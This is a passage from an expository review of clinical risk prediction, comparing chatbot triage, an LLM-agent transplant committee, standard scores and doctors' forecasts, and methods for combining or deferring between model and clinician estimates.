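Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined part of OpenAI's objection. They gave the 60 basic cases to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used both the original text and a rewrite styled as a patient's message, and asked for answers either as a single letter or in ordinary prose. Two language models sorted the prose answers into the four levels.

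| Case text | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The format clearly matters, as OpenAI argued, but prose answers produced more apparent misses than letter answers. Every emergency rated too low was placed in the 24-to-48-hour category, though many of the answers in that category were more urgent than it implies. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. About 60% of all prose answers similarly depended on a further fact. Nobody supplied that fact, so the experiment doesn't show how a full conversation would have ended.

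Some of the apparent error also reflects disagreement among doctors. In every format, the urgency rating for the asthma case without measurements was usually too low, but the physician who checked a sample of the answers did not agree that the case needed the emergency room.

In a smaller experiment with a different asthma case, format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the letter for emergency care in none of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers. Estimating the probability of an emergency from the share of repeated answers that chose emergency care would have given 0% for letter answers and 100% for prose.

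### Psychiatric emergencies

Chatbots can also err mostly by overestimating urgency. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 invented psychiatric cases. GPT-5.4 wrote each case to fit a chosen level of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked the cases. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 ratings of emergencies (5.5%). Across all levels of urgency, they made 786 errors, of which 763 were overestimates.

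These chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. Relabeling each chatbot's answers by a fixed rule improved accuracy without missing more emergencies, much as a new threshold improved Qwen3-8B's predictions of death. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that safety training may have made the chatbots more cautious, but they did not test this. The reference levels were also uncertain, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

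The chatbots rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. Repeating the questions gave nearly identical results, so neither checking the stated confidence nor asking again would have revealed the misses.

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, and the newest models in the triage studies are GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries. Newer models may do better, but the psychiatric test gives little reason to assume so. In four pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model from the same family, the newer model's share of emergencies recognized ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower to 7.1 points higher. ChatGPT Health may also have changed since January. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a new space in ChatGPT for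 medical records.

### A simulated transplant committee

Hospital committees decide who may join the waiting list for a liver. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in April 2026 simulated such a committee with several copies of a language model, or agents, each assigned a role such as liver specialist, surgeon, cardiologist or social worker. The agents judged whether a transplant was likely to improve survival at six months and one year, according to *AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, an account by UHN, the Toronto hospital network that led the work.

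The researchers used American registry data on more than 8,000 people who received a liver transplant between 2004 and 2023. They added invented patients with conditions that rule out a transplant, and the agents identified these conditions with 98% accuracy. York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* gives the agents' accuracy in predicting survival as 95% at six months and 92% at one year. UHN gives 92% at six months and 95% at one year.

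For the real patients, the agents were judged mainly against survival, not against a committee's reasoning. But past committees had already chosen all of these patients. The data include no outcomes for people the committees turned away, so the study can't show whether the agents would have found good candidates among them. The invented patients don't fill this gap, because their correct answers were built into the cases.

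The survival figures are also less impressive than they look. Roughly nine in ten American liver recipients survive the first year, so a program that approved every real patient would be right about 90% of the time. Overall accuracy doesn't show the two numbers that matter, which are how many of the patients who died the agents would have declined and how many survivors they would also have declined.

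Survival after a transplant is not the same as treatment benefit, which the UK liver score at least tries to estimate. The published accuracy figures also don't measure calibration.

Neither institution names the language model in its account. *The AI Agent in the Room* (Hasjim, Azafar and Lee, 2024), posted in December 2024, appears to be an early version of the study, so at least the first results came from a model that is now old. The researchers present the system as support for transplant teams, who would keep final responsibility, and are now evaluating it at several centers in different countries.

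### What differs from a fixed score

The Epic Deterioration Index always computes the same number from the same inputs, and its target, however awkward, is fixed. A hospital can run it for some months without showing clinicians the scores, then use the results to choose a threshold. A language model's target depends on the question it is given. The model can give different answers to "Is this an emergency?" and "Should I see a doctor today?" for the same patient, and neither question specifies an outcome that anyone could later check.

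A hospital can remove much of this difference by fixing the model version, the wording, the form of the answer and the outcome being predicted. It then has something close to an ordinary risk score, which it can validate and recalibrate, but it has to repeat the work whenever the supplier updates the model. People typing at home can't do any of this, because each person describes the situation differently.

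People at home may also leave out the facts that matter most. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a randomized study by Bean and others in which members of the public gave chatbots incomplete information or misread the answers. The study used models from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a test in which researchers supply every relevant fact can't show whether they do.

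Someone at home may also have only the chatbot's answer to go on, with nobody to catch a mistake. By contrast, a nurse who gets a ward alert can examine the patient, and a Copenhagen dispatcher could ignore a warning. If the chatbot is too cautious, the user makes a needless trip and a doctor corrects the error. If it tells someone with a worsening asthma attack to wait a day, no clinician learns of the case until the patient gets worse.

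A chatbot could refer doubtful cases to a clinician, but it would need a reliable way to identify them. All 23 missed psychiatric emergencies had high-confidence answers, so a rule that referred only less confident answers would have referred none of them.

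## Doctors' estimates against model estimates in intensive care

Intensive-care doctors usually have an estimate of a patient's chances before software computes one. Researchers have compared expert forecasts with formulas since before the first intensive-care scores existed. The results depend heavily on what information each forecast used and when it was made.

### Meehl and the broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of forecasting from facts about a person. An expert can weigh the facts mentally, or a formula can combine them. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the expert, even though many formulas were crude.

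Meehl also described a case where a person should override the formula. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but somebody knows that he has just broken his leg. The injury means he won't go, but the formula doesn't account for it because broken legs are too rare to appear in its data.

People treat facts as decisive when they are not. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor knows a decisive fact in 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Correcting only those 5 raises the number of correct predictions to 85. If the doctor also reverses the formula in 19 other cases because of facts that only look decisive, and the formula was right in 16 of them, the number falls to 72.

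*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, updated the comparison with 136 studies of human health and behavior. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%.

These studies mainly tested how well each side combined facts. An intensive-care doctor also gathers facts by examining the patient and talking to the family, and much of what the doctor learns never reaches the model. Doctors could therefore make better forecasts than a formula even if they are worse at weighing the same facts.

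### SUPPORT

SUPPORT, a large American project of the early 1990s, compared a model with doctors who had this advantage. Its patients were seriously ill adults in five teaching hospitals. Their diagnoses included respiratory failure, cirrhosis, coma and lung cancer, and almost half of them died within six months.

In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) used data from 4,301 patients to build a model that estimated a patient's chance of surviving 180 days from 16 facts. The facts were the diagnosis, age, days already spent in hospital, whether the patient had cancer, neurological function, and 11 physiological measurements from the third day of the study. They tested the model on 4,028 later patients, whose doctors also gave estimates on the third day and could use everything they knew about the patient.

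The doctors ranked patients as well as the model, which had an AUROC of 0.78, but the model was slightly better calibrated. The comparison may have favored the model, since the test patients came from the same kind of teaching hospitals as the patients used to build it.

Combining the model's forecast with the doctor's raised the AUROC to 0.82, which removed almost a fifth of the ranking errors. The combination also more reliably identified patients who were very likely to live or to die. Each forecast therefore reflected information, or a way of weighing it, that the other lacked.

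### Giving doctors the forecasts

The project's second phase tested whether the forecasts improved care. In *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, Connors, Dawson and colleagues randomly assigned 4,804 patients and their doctors by specialty group. Doctors in the intervention group received the patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next six months, and forecasts of disability and of the result of resuscitation. A specially trained nurse talked with the patient, the family and the staff about the prognosis and the patient's wishes.

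In the first phase, only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders came within two days of death.

The intervention had almost no effect. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation, compared with 37% in the control group. Doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders no earlier, and patients spent about as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died (adjusted ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07). Doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes may have improved a little (ratio 1.22, interval 0.99 to 1.49). Reported pain did not improve and may have been slightly worse.

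The trial tested the nurse and the forecasts together, so it can't show the effect of either alone. Since the two together made so little difference, the forecasts alone are unlikely to have made more.

In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) examined ten explanations that critics had offered for the intervention's failure and judged each inadequate. Some critics thought doctors had ignored the nurses too readily, while others thought the intervention was too polite, presented its information badly or started too late. Several of the paper's authors had worked on SUPPORT, so they were not neutral about whether the trial had been carried out badly.

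Another possible reason is that the forecasts seldom surprised the doctors, who already ranked patients as well as the model did. The model's AUROC was 0.78, so many of its forecasts must also have been in the middle of the range, and a 50% chance of surviving six months doesn't settle whether to continue treatment.

*Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, a pilot trial whose protocol appeared in 2024, counts how often emergency doctors change the treatment plan after seeing a machine-learned risk of death within 31 days. The model uses only age, sex and laboratory results from the first two hours. Its AUROC in three outside hospitals was between 0.88 and 0.98. A forecast can help patients only if it changes their treatment, though the new plan isn't necessarily better.

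### Doctors ahead in the first 24 hours

In intensive care, doctors have done better against the standard severity scores than the older literature on experts would suggest. Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues (2006), in *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit*, reviewed 12 studies in which doctors and a score both predicted death in the unit or in hospital, based on the first 24 hours. In the seven studies that could be pooled, the AUROC was 0.85 for doctors and 0.63 for scores.

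That gap probably overstates the doctors' lead. The review also gives diagnostic odds ratios, which are the odds that patients who died had been forecast to die, divided by the same odds for survivors. In the seven studies, the ratio was 12.4 for doctors, more than five times the 2.3 for scores. Across all 12 studies, the doctors' ratio was only 1.9 times that of the scores.

The pooled results cover discrimination but not calibration. Sinuff and colleagues considered doctors' and models' estimates only moderately accurate, and doubted that first-day forecasts were much use for decisions about individual patients.

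Timing may explain part of the contrast with SUPPORT. On the first day, a score is based on few measurements, while a doctor can see how ill the patient looks. By the third day, the measurements show whether treatment is working. But SUPPORT also predicted a different outcome, survival at six months, and used a model built for its own patients.

A doctor's forecast can also be self-fulfilling, unlike a score that nobody sees. Rocker, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, followed 851 patients on ventilators in 15 hospitals. Every day, a doctor and a nurse estimated each patient's chance of surviving intensive care. When doctors put it below 10%, staff withdrew ventilation, dialysis and drugs to support blood pressure more often. An estimate that low predicted death more strongly than the severity of the illness did.

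A nurse's estimate of survival below 10% did not independently predict death. Nurses watch the same patients but usually don't decide when to withdraw treatment, so the difference is consistent with doctors' forecasts being partly self-fulfilling. Doctors may also just be better forecasters. Their low estimates predicted death most strongly among patients with less severe organ failure, either because the doctors knew something the organ scores didn't capture or because their pessimism mattered most for patients who might have lived.

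Doctors gave 341 patients a chance of survival below 10% at least once, but only 304 patients in the study died in intensive care. At least 37 of the 341, or 11%, therefore survived intensive care, even though withdrawal of treatment must have reduced the number of survivors. By this rough check, the low estimates were too pessimistic as a group, though some may have reflected a single bad day.

### When doctors and nurses are sure

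A study in five Philadelphia intensive-care units in 2013 and 2014 used longer-term forecasts, which are less prone to this problem. It enrolled 303 patients between their third and sixth day in intensive care. All had needed a ventilator or drugs to support their blood pressure. For each patient, a doctor and a nurse gave yes-or-no predictions for several outcomes, including death within six months, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

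For death within six months, the AUROC was 0.76 for doctors and 0.69 for nurses. Doctors rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for about 40% of patients. Their AUROC was 0.90 for those patients and 0.70 for the rest. The published ratios imply that 33 of the 35 patients whom doctors confidently expected to die did so, as did about three quarters of those whom they expected to die with less confidence. For nurses' confident predictions of death, the figure was 32 of 37.

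The doctors' confidence was therefore a guide to how accurate their forecasts were, unlike the chatbots' confidence in the psychiatric test. Doctors were probably surest about the easiest patients, which makes their confidence useful for judging which forecasts deserve more weight. Forecasts were better still when a doctor and a nurse agreed and both were sure, although only 66 patients met that condition.

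Doctors were poor at predicting whether survivors would think and remember normally (AUROC 0.61), and only slightly better when they were confident (0.62). A family deciding about life support may care as much about the patient's thinking and memory as about survival.

The researchers also built models from the patients' records, including a standard severity score. Adding the doctors' and nurses' predictions and confidence to these models improved the forecasts of death, as in SUPPORT. Self-fulfilling forecasts can't explain much of the doctors' accuracy, because doctors had predicted only 29 of the 69 deaths in hospital.

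Yes-or-no answers can't be tested for calibration in the usual way. A doctor who says "yes" may mean 55% or 95%, and the confidence ratings don't translate into percentages.

### How doctors' probabilities go wrong

The calibration of doctors' probability estimates varies. In *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, four groups with different levels of experience were all reasonably well calibrated. The more expert groups did better mainly because they were better at distinguishing patients who would survive from those who would not.

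Elsewhere, intensive-care staff have overestimated deaths. Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues (2022), in *PREMIUMS*, asked doctors and nurses in Ghent for estimates within 24 hours of admission. For 602 patients, the average predicted risk of dying in the unit was 15.1%, but 8.5% died. *ICU physicians’ and internists’ survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission* cites a French study in which intensive-care doctors overestimated deaths among both the patients they admitted and those they turned away.

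Some of this overestimation may be arithmetic. If a patient's true risk of death is 2%, an estimate can be at most 2 points too low but up to 98 points too high. In a unit where most patients survive, careless estimates will therefore tend to raise the average estimate.

Doctors can also be far too optimistic. *Physicians' ability to predict hospital mortality in acutely deteriorating patients* (Ramos, Dias and Forte, 2018) reports forecasts from a Brazilian hospital short of intensive-care beds, recorded when a doctor requested a bed for a patient. Of the patients expected to survive without disability, 34% died in hospital. The forecasts' AUROC was only 0.61, and more expert doctors did no better. Some of these patients may have died because they didn't get a bed, which would make the forecasts look worse than they were.

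*Predicting survival and neurological outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using machine learning* cites research on terminally ill patients in which doctors overestimated survival time by a factor of five on average. According to a commentary published by CancerNetwork, the SUPPORT researchers did not see such optimism, so doctors aren't always this optimistic.

People also give different estimates for the same patients. *The simple observational critical care studies* found that in a Dutch unit, medical students expected 11% of patients to die in hospital, nurses 15% and doctors 17%, so at least two of the three groups must have been wrong on average.

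*The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (1995) separates these errors. The probability score, also called the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If d is the share of patients who die, it equals

d(1 − d)(1 − slope)² + bias² + scatter.

The slope here is the average forecast for patients who die minus the average for survivors, and is different from the calibration slope described earlier. Bias is the average forecast minus the death rate. Scatter is the variance of the forecasts among patients with the same outcome. It includes inconsistency, such as a doctor giving different risks to two similar patients.

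In this invented example, 20% of the patients die.

| | Doctor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast for patients who die | 60% | 40% |
| Average forecast for survivors | 25% | 15% |
| Slope | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Bias | 12 points too high | 0 |
| Scatter | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Brier score | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| Brier score with the bias removed | 0.108 | 0.120 |

The doctor separates patients who die from those who survive better than the model does, but loses that advantage by overstating everyone's risk and being less consistent. A model applies the same weights to every patient, so its scatter comes only from differences in its inputs. Its typical fault is a small slope, because it lacks facts that would move a patient's risk far from the average. A model fitted to local patients has little bias, at least at first.

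*Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models* compared doctors in intensive care with models that updated their forecasts over several days. The doctors had a higher AUROC (0.78 to 0.79, depending on the day) than the models (0.71 to 0.74), but the Brier scores were about the same (0.15 to 0.18 for doctors and 0.16 to 0.18 for models). Models that included the doctors' forecasts did best on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.13 to 0.16.

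Combining human and model estimates doesn't always help this much. In *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality*, staff ranked newly admitted patients by risk of death about as well as a scoring system did, and combining their estimates with the score brought little improvement. The nurses ranked patients very well, but only the most experienced nurses were well calibrated.

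### Machine-learned models

Most of the scores in the older comparisons were simple. Newer models can follow hundreds of measurements over time, which may suit them to predicting events a few hours away. Burger, Pasquier and colleagues, in *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, compared intensive-care clinicians with machine-learned models at predicting imminent failure of the circulation or breathing. In their early results, from 2025, the models did clearly better, though the clinicians' judgment still added something. A model can be expected to do well at this task because a doctor responsible for many beds can't watch every trend on every monitor.

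Doctors and a model were more evenly matched in predicting kidney injury. Health Exec's *Algorithm guides care of ICU patients at risk of acute kidney injury* reports on a Belgian study in which doctors estimated 252 patients' risk of kidney injury at admission, the next morning and after 24 hours. A machine-learned model ranked the patients by risk about as well as the doctors did, but it was better calibrated.

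*Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* (2025) compared a model with doctors' discharge decisions rather than their predictions. The model largely agreed with doctors about who could leave intensive care, but identified suitable patients earlier. Earlier discharge could free beds, but the model may have missed a reason for waiting. A comparison with past discharges can't show how patients would have fared if they had left sooner.

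A fairly simple model can sometimes predict deaths better than doctors do. In *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models*, a modified SOFA score predicted in-hospital deaths better than senior emergency medicine trainees did. The trainees did about as well as qSOFA, a three-item version of SOFA.

### First impressions of sepsis

Doctors' estimates have been clearly better than models' in the first minutes of an emergency. *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack, Scott and colleagues, 2024) covered 2,484 critically ill patients at one American emergency department, excluding injuries and other cases with an obvious cause. Fifteen minutes after a patient arrived, the doctor rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. The researchers then computed four standard scores from the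 chart and built a logistic regression model from the same records. Eleven percent of the patients had a discharge diagnosis of sepsis.

The last column gives the share of patients whose charts had enough data at 15 minutes to compute the score (Morgenstern 2024, *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*).

| | AUROC at 15 minutes | Patients with enough data |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's impression | 0.90 | |
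| Logistic regression model | 0.84 | |
| qSOFA | 0.67 | 100% |
| SIRS | 0.67 | 7% |
| SOFA | 0.67 | 2% |
| MEWS | 0.66 | 59% |

The comparison with SOFA is hardly fair, since the chart almost never had the necessary laboratory results. But missing data can't be the whole explanation, because qSOFA could be computed for everyone and did no better. The results at 60 minutes were similar.

The reference standard may favor the doctors, because an emergency doctor who suspects sepsis writes it in the notes, and colleagues may carry the diagnosis through to discharge. Asking doctors about sepsis could also have prompted them to consider it. Morgenstern, an emergency doctor who admits to disliking decision tools, argues that the standard could equally have put the doctors at a disadvantage, because some patients probably developed sepsis only after leaving the emergency department. Doctors had rated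 sepsis unlikely in ten patients who were later diagnosed with it, but all ten had received antibiotics in the emergency department.

Those antibiotics are also a reason to test the calibration of the doctors' numbers. The researchers counted a mark above 50 as a prediction of sepsis, but doctors were evidently treating patients at much lower levels of suspicion. The median mark was 81 for patients with sepsis and 8 for the others. The marks therefore separated the two groups well, but they may not have been calibrated in the low range where doctors decide whether to start antibiotics.

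All of these patients were visibly very ill when they arrived. Morgenstern points out that the harder cases are people who look fairly well at first and deteriorate over the next day, and suggests that a model might detect risks in them that doctors miss.

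## Rules for when a machine should defer to a human who disagrees

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating at 40%, and a doctor who has just examined the patient says 70%. A hospital that always defers to the doctor would use 70%. That is sometimes right, but the best estimate could be lower or higher, depending on what the doctor knows.

Assume that both are calibrated and rely on separate evidence. More exactly, their evidence has to be independent given the outcome. Among patients who will deteriorate, those with alarming laboratory results look no worse at the bedside than the others, and the same is true among patients who will not. Each estimate then multiplies the starting odds. A base rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. The model raises them to 0.67, a factor of 2.67, and the doctor raises them to 2.33, a factor of 9.33. Applying both factors gives 0.25 × 2.67 × 9.33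 = 6.2, or a probability of 86%. The general formula is

combined odds = model's odds × doctor's odds ÷ base odds.

The combined estimate is higher than either the model's or the doctor's because the two are based on different evidence of risk. If their evidence overlaps, the combined estimate changes, even if each uses its evidence fully.

| What the doctor saw | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| Separate evidence only | 86% |
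| Everything the model saw, and more | 70% |
| Only what the model saw | 40% |

A plain average gives 55%, which matches none of these. Averaging works best when two judges look at the same evidence and make independent mistakes. If their mistakes are equally large on average, it halves the mean squared error. When the judges have separate evidence, the average is too cautious.

The formula also needs calibrated inputs. If only half of the patients whom this doctor rates at 70% deteriorate, the doctor's odds should be 1, and the combined estimate falls to 73%. Such corrections can be large: the intensive-care staff in Ghent predicted far more deaths than occurred. A hospital can estimate the corrections and the overlap together by fitting past cases to

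log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the model + c × log-odds of the doctor.

If the model's and the doctor's estimates are calibrated and draw on separate evidence, their weights, b and c, are both 1. If the doctor's estimate adds nothing to the model's, c is 0. In SUPPORT, a combined forecast ranked patients better than either the doctors or the model alone.

### Testing whether doctors add information

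A doctor can be less accurate than a score overall and still know something the score leaves out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this and applies it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The standard score for these patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin. Under the guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can go home.

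The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was back in hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these bad outcomes.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Share of other patients sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
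| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

On these figures, a hospital might conclude that the score should replace the doctors. The test asks a different question, in four steps:

1. Find pairs of patients who match on all nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions.
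3. Count the wrong decisions in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If doctors used only the nine facts, plus some random variation, swapping their decisions within matched pairs of patients would not change the number of errors on average. Among 1,000 matched pairs, a swap would have changed the number of errors in 44. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who had a bad outcome and sent the other one home. In the other two, they had done the reverse. Chance alone would produce about 22 of each.

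The doctors therefore knew something that no formula could extract from those nine facts, perhaps that a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score ignores. A model with more inputs might capture some of it, and *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) examines whether doctors add a signal that no feasible algorithm could extract. The decision itself may also explain some of the 42 pairs, because an admitted patient is more likely to get the urgent treatment that makes the admission count as correct. Counting patients who came back reduces this problem but does not remove it.

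### Learning to defer

Combining estimates requires a doctor's opinion on every patient. A cheaper approach, called learning to defer, trains software to decide which cases to pass to a human before the human has looked at them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which gives a diagnosis, together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. To make the fewest errors, the system should defer when

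chance that the classifier is right ≤ chance that the expert is right

for patients like this one. A classifier that is right 90% of the time should therefore defer to an expert who is right 95% of the time. One that is right only 55% of the time should not defer to an expert who is right half the time.

The training data are past cases with the correct diagnosis and the expert's answer. The method treats "defer" as one more possible diagnosis. For each case, the penalty is

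−log(probability of the correct diagnosis) − log(probability of "defer"),

where the second term counts only if the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing this penalty leads to the rule above, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Training both parts together also lets a small model concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong.

Researchers used simulated experts to test a method for deciding when a model should defer. In one test, the expert recognized five of ten kinds of photograph perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the model and expert together were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a method that estimated the model's and the expert's reliability separately. Another test used more than 224,000 chest X-rays. The simulated radiologist was always right if the patient had a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise.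 The system's best AUROC was about 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the other method's, depending on the disease. Real radiologists' errors follow no such simple pattern and may be much harder to learn.

Mozannar and Sontag also tried deferring to the radiologist whenever the classifier's confidence was low. Most X-rays don't show a given disease, so the classifier was very confident when it answered "no". None of those cases went to the radiologist, even when the patient had the disease. This happened even though the researchers had recalibrated the confidence scores.

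If a model's confidence is miscalibrated, deferring to a human based on it can be worse than never deferring. In an invented example, a doctor is right 80% of the time, so the system defers to the doctor when the model's stated confidence is below 80%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Model's stated confidence | 95% | 70% | |
| Right if the model decides | 70 | 90 | 160 |
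| Right if the doctor decides | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Right if the system defers on stated confidence | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Right if the system defers on true accuracy | 80 | 90 | 170 |

The doctor gets the patients whom the model would have judged better, and the model keeps those who needed the doctor.

### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe a system called CoDoC that leaves the model unchanged and uses only its score. Most of the researchers worked at Google or its subsidiary DeepMind. The system works as follows:

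1. For a set of past cases, collect the model's score, the clinicians' verdict and the truth, such as a biopsy result.
2. Estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, smoothing over neighboring scores so that a few odd cases don't decide the matter.
3. Find the range of scores where the clinicians do better, given a chosen trade-off between missed disease and false alarms.
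4. Pass new cases in that range to the clinicians and let the model decide the others.

The score does not have to be calibrated, because the second step relies on observed results. The main test used past breast X-rays from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In Britain, two specialists normally read each X-ray, with a third opinion if needed. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the system clears.

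| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to them, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to them, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last version did at least as well as the human readers on both measures and cut the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. False alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, a drop of about a fifth, although the abstract says 25%. The version set to find more cancers would wrongly recall about 18 more women for each additional cancer found. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity "non-inferior", but they allowed a margin of five points.

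CoDoC also chose between radiologists and five commercial models in tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three of the models but did not help with the two best. Even when the researchers let the deferral rule use up to ten score ranges and tuned it on the test cases, which should have inflated its results, there was almost no gain.

The radiologists may still have had something to add. CoDoC selects either the machine's answer or the radiologist's before it has the radiologist's opinion, so it cannot combine the two. In the opening example, it would use 40% or 70%, never 86%. A formula that combined the score with the radiologist's verdict might have done better. All these results also come from past records, and radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were seeing only those a machine had referred to them.

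### When a human decides after seeing the model

More often, a clinician sees the model's output and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Humans made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems. The results are in Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations.

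| Comparison | Difference for the combination |
|---|---|
| With humans alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, where humans were better | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

Giving humans the last word improved accuracy where they were better judges than the AI and reduced it where they were worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. For every 100 reviews, people must have overruled the AI wrongly four more times than they did so correctly. For example, if they overruled it 20 times, they would have been right 8 times and wrong 12 times. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people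 were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. But the pooled results varied widely, and the participants ranged from doctors to paid online workers. Comparing the human-AI combination with whichever side scored higher alone is also slightly unfair, because luck contributes to the higher score. And when a person and a program judge the same photograph, the person can't use private knowledge that might justify an override. Still, AI has improved greatly since 2023, so humans are probably now the weaker judges in more of these tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes from the same data that human involvement in such tasks tends to make the results worse unless the collaboration is carefully designed.

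Wrong advice can also lead people to abandon a correct judgment. Accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it is called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters had made up the suggestions and included many more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so the study shows how strongly wrong advice can mislead rather than how often it does.

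Other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice made a right decision about ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

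Randomized trials of language models have had mixed results. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one trial, although the model did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* also calls the evidence from realistic settings limited and mixed.

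The formula for combining odds also gives the wrong answer if the doctor sees the model's estimate first. Suppose the base rate is 20%, and the doctor's own evidence and the model's separate evidence would each raise the probability to 40%. A doctor who sees the model's estimate and combines the two correctly will say 64%. If the software then combines that answer with the model's 40% again, it gets 83%, because it has counted the model's evidence twice.

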